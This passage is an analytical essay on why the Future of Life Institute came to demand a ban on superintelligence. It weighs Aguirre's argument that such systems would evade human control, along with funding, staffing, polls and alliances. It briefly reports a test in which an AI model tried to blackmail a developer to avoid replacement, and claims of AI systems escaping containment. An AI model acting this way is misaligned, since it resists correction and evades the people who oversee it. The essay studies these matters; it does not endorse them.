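Losing trust in companies is a reason to prefer laws to promises, but strict licensing might be enough to address that distrust. FLI therefore needed another reason to ask for a ban on superintelligence.

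### Growing doubt about control

The most likely further reason is that FLI's leaders doubted anyone could control a superintelligence. *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre's fullest argument for this view, defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. It then gives three arguments that people could not keep these abilities.

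Aguirre first argues that a system people try to restrain has reasons to get round the restraints, and that a superintelligence would be faster and better at strategy than its supervisors. Even if developers made it share human goals, he argues, the difference in speed and complexity would still make control meaningless. He compares people to a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of his company's rate, so that an eight-hour working day passes in less than ten minutes and a year in about a week. Even loyal staff would have to make nearly all the decisions without him. Finally, Aguirre argues that companies in a race have little reason to build strong controls, and that customers have strong economic reasons to hand over more and more decisions to AI.

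Aguirre concludes that a superintelligence would "absorb power" from its makers instead of giving it to them, so the first country to build one would only determine "who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world". This is a stronger objection to the entente strategy than the risk of an accident, because better engineering would not remove it. Anthropic's Jack Clark relayed the argument in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), so people in the industry knew of it.

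*Control Inversion* came out in November 2025, too late to have caused the October Statement. Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) reported that the work had left Aguirre "more convinced than ever", so he was already convinced before it. His interviews show him growing more certain during 2025. In an interview with Filan published in February, he compared people to ten kindergartners who hire a chief executive and cannot possibly control him. But when he discussed whether controlling superintelligence was an unsolvable problem, he said, "I think we don't know." By July he was telling Greenberg (2025), in *AI*, that people could no more control it than a fern could control General Motors. He cited a recent test in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail a developer to avoid being replaced.

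This explanation is the closest in date to the Statement, but the evidence for it is thin. It consists only of Aguirre's remarks in two interviews, and he already expected people to lose control when he wrote *Close the Gates* in 2023. Doubt about control also does not lead everyone to support a ban. Aguirre told Greenberg he had some hope that capable models would settle on moral rules compatible with human survival. Someone with more of that hope might build a superintelligence and rely on its goodwill.

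Under the Statement, FLI would lift the ban only once scientists agree that superintelligence will be built "safely and controllably". *Control Inversion* recommends no policy, but if its argument is right, no developer can meet that condition with present methods. Aguirre leaves open one possible route, in which developers would formally verify their systems and expand their abilities gradually, but says it would need a "near-complete reversal" of current practice. In his view, the ban would therefore be close to permanent, though FLI presents it as conditional.

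### Money, leaders and staff

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a gift to FLI that Longterm Wiki values at $665.8 million. According to MEXC, he gave tokens named after a dog meme and expected FLI to be able to sell only a small part of them, but it reportedly raised about $500 million. That sum is 50 times Elon Musk's 2015 gift and would cover nearly 29 years of FLI's expenses, which Longterm Wiki lists as $17.4 million a year.

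Buterin's 2021 donation meant FLI could offend companies and rich donors without risking its survival. The money probably made a large campaign possible without deciding what it would demand, though this is an inference, since neither Tegmark nor Aguirre named money as a reason in these interviews. If the money had caused the change, harder demands should have followed soon after 2021, but the pause letter came about two years later, within days of GPT-4's release. There is also little sign that AI companies had been paying FLI to stay friendly, since its main early money came from Musk and Open Philanthropy. Buterin was not paying for the new policy either, and he later warned that large-scale lobbying and centralised AI safety policies could have unintended consequences.

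New leadership explains even less, because FLI had already demanded the ban before Aguirre's promotion. In November 2025 Tegmark was still president and Aguirre was executive director. By the following August Tegmark was chair, and in September Aguirre was president and chief executive. His promotion might have suited a stricter policy, since he had taken the harder line in public first. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* lists five board members, the same five people who founded the institute in 2014.

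The staff changed much more, from only volunteers in 2015 to the 38 people listed on the page, 20 of them in policy. They include a labour outreach specialist and a liaison to American religious groups, roles that suit an organisation gathering signatures from unions and churches. The page gives no starting dates, and these appointments could as easily have resulted from the new strategy as caused it.

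### Public opinion and new allies

Polls do not show a rise in public agreement with FLI before the Statement that could explain its stronger demands. In September 2023 Tegmark cited a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. That month he also urged politicians to listen to voters instead of lobbyists. FLI's own poll in October 2025 found 64% opposed to building superhuman AI under present conditions. The questions differ too much to prove that opinion stood still, but FLI already believed in 2023 that most of the public was on its side.

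Politicians moved later. In TIME's *Max Tegmark* (2026), published in August, Tegmark said of the previous three months, "I haven’t seen as much shift in U.S. policymaking in the past decade." That shift came after both the Statement and the Pro-Human Declaration, so it can help explain only the September demands. In *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026), he again saw concern breaking through in Washington, after a bipartisan Senate briefing and the Pro-Human Assembly. Tegmark's organisation was trying to produce such a shift, but the bills introduced in Congress in 2026 support his accounts.

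The allies had more influence on the breadth of the demands than on the ban. Unions and religious groups helped write the declaration, which, unlike the Statement, covers jobs, families and monopolies. Yet FLI may have wanted to broaden its programme anyway. In July 2025, months before the New Orleans meeting, Aguirre told Greenberg that he feared a runaway rogue AI less than companies using far more powerful tools to maximise attention and revenue, as they already do. In a 2026 episode of FLI's podcast, he discussed races for people's attention and emotional attachment alongside the race to superintelligence. Aguirre and the new allies may simply have shared these concerns.

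### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026, FLI itself stressed alarming events as the reason for its harder demands. Aguirre wrote that AI products were "escaping containment and committing crimes", and the hack of Hugging Face that summer gave him a concrete example. The timing of the new demands fits this explanation. He wanted every country to act immediately, and he set a lower bar for prosecuting executives than the March declaration had.

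The incidents may also help explain why he listed measures that one country could adopt at once and left out a ban that would work best as a treaty. He did not explain the omission, so this is a guess about his motives.

Earlier incidents do not explain the earlier demands well. The blackmail test came before the Statement, but it took place in an artificial setting and hurt nobody. Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its Claude model to automate 80–90% of an espionage campaign, which FLI's newsletter called a preview of what was to come. But the report appeared in November 2025, after FLI had launched the Statement. The declaration's call for prison sentences for executives also came before the Hugging Face attack.

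FLI's leaders had expected incidents for years. In 2023 Tegmark predicted "a lot of lesser disasters" before anything that could threaten human extinction, and hoped that liability for them would make companies more careful. When such events came, they gave him and Aguirre better evidence for what they already believed, and may have done more to change other people's minds. According to the summary on FLI's home page, its July 2026 newsletter reported a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI and a request from more than 1,000 AI company employees for an option to slow down.

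### Whether the aims changed at all

All of these explanations assume that FLI came to want something new. Its leaders may instead have wanted the same thing for years and only changed how they asked for it.

Some of the thinking behind the later demands was already public in 2023. That November, Aguirre argued that superhuman general AI should not be built, "perhaps not ever". In *Written statement of Dr Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, written for a series of Senate meetings that autumn, Tegmark placed superintelligence in the most dangerous of three categories and argued that people could have AI's benefits without it. He was calling for an "FDA for AI" by September 2023, and still was three years later. He used the phrase "suicide race" in a 2024 essay, but a commenter had already praised it under Madhav's *The case for halting AI development*, a summary of a Tegmark interview.

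Even the terms of the ban proposed in the October 2025 Statement had appeared before. When Filan asked which policies FLI advocated, Aguirre listed mandatory licences, a pause on AGI and no superintelligence without "provable safety guarantees". He said this was broadly what FLI had written on its website. In March 2025 he added in *Keep the Future Human* that people might one day build more powerful systems, but only once they understood the science well enough to do so safely, and only if "humanity as a whole" decided to. The Statement's two conditions are close to these.

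The Statement therefore looks like a decision to put an existing view at the centre of a campaign, rather than a change of mind. It still mattered that FLI adopted the view, because Aguirre had presented his 2023 paper as his own opinion. None of these interviews and essays explains why FLI waited almost two years. Tegmark said in 2023 that he first wanted people to feel safe discussing a slowdown, so FLI may have been waiting until enough of them would sign, which would fit the Statement's emphasis on common knowledge.

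The rival reading is wrong about the years before 2023. The Asilomar principles allowed people to build superintelligence if they did it for everyone's benefit, and a change of tactics alone cannot explain the move from that position to a ban. Aguirre also distinguished the pause letter from FLI's earlier campaigns against autonomous and nuclear weapons, which he told Filan were "less directly contrary to the aims of the major companies". Below the names of its policy team, FLI's staff page still carries the older advice to support safety research and "not to impede the development of this new technology".
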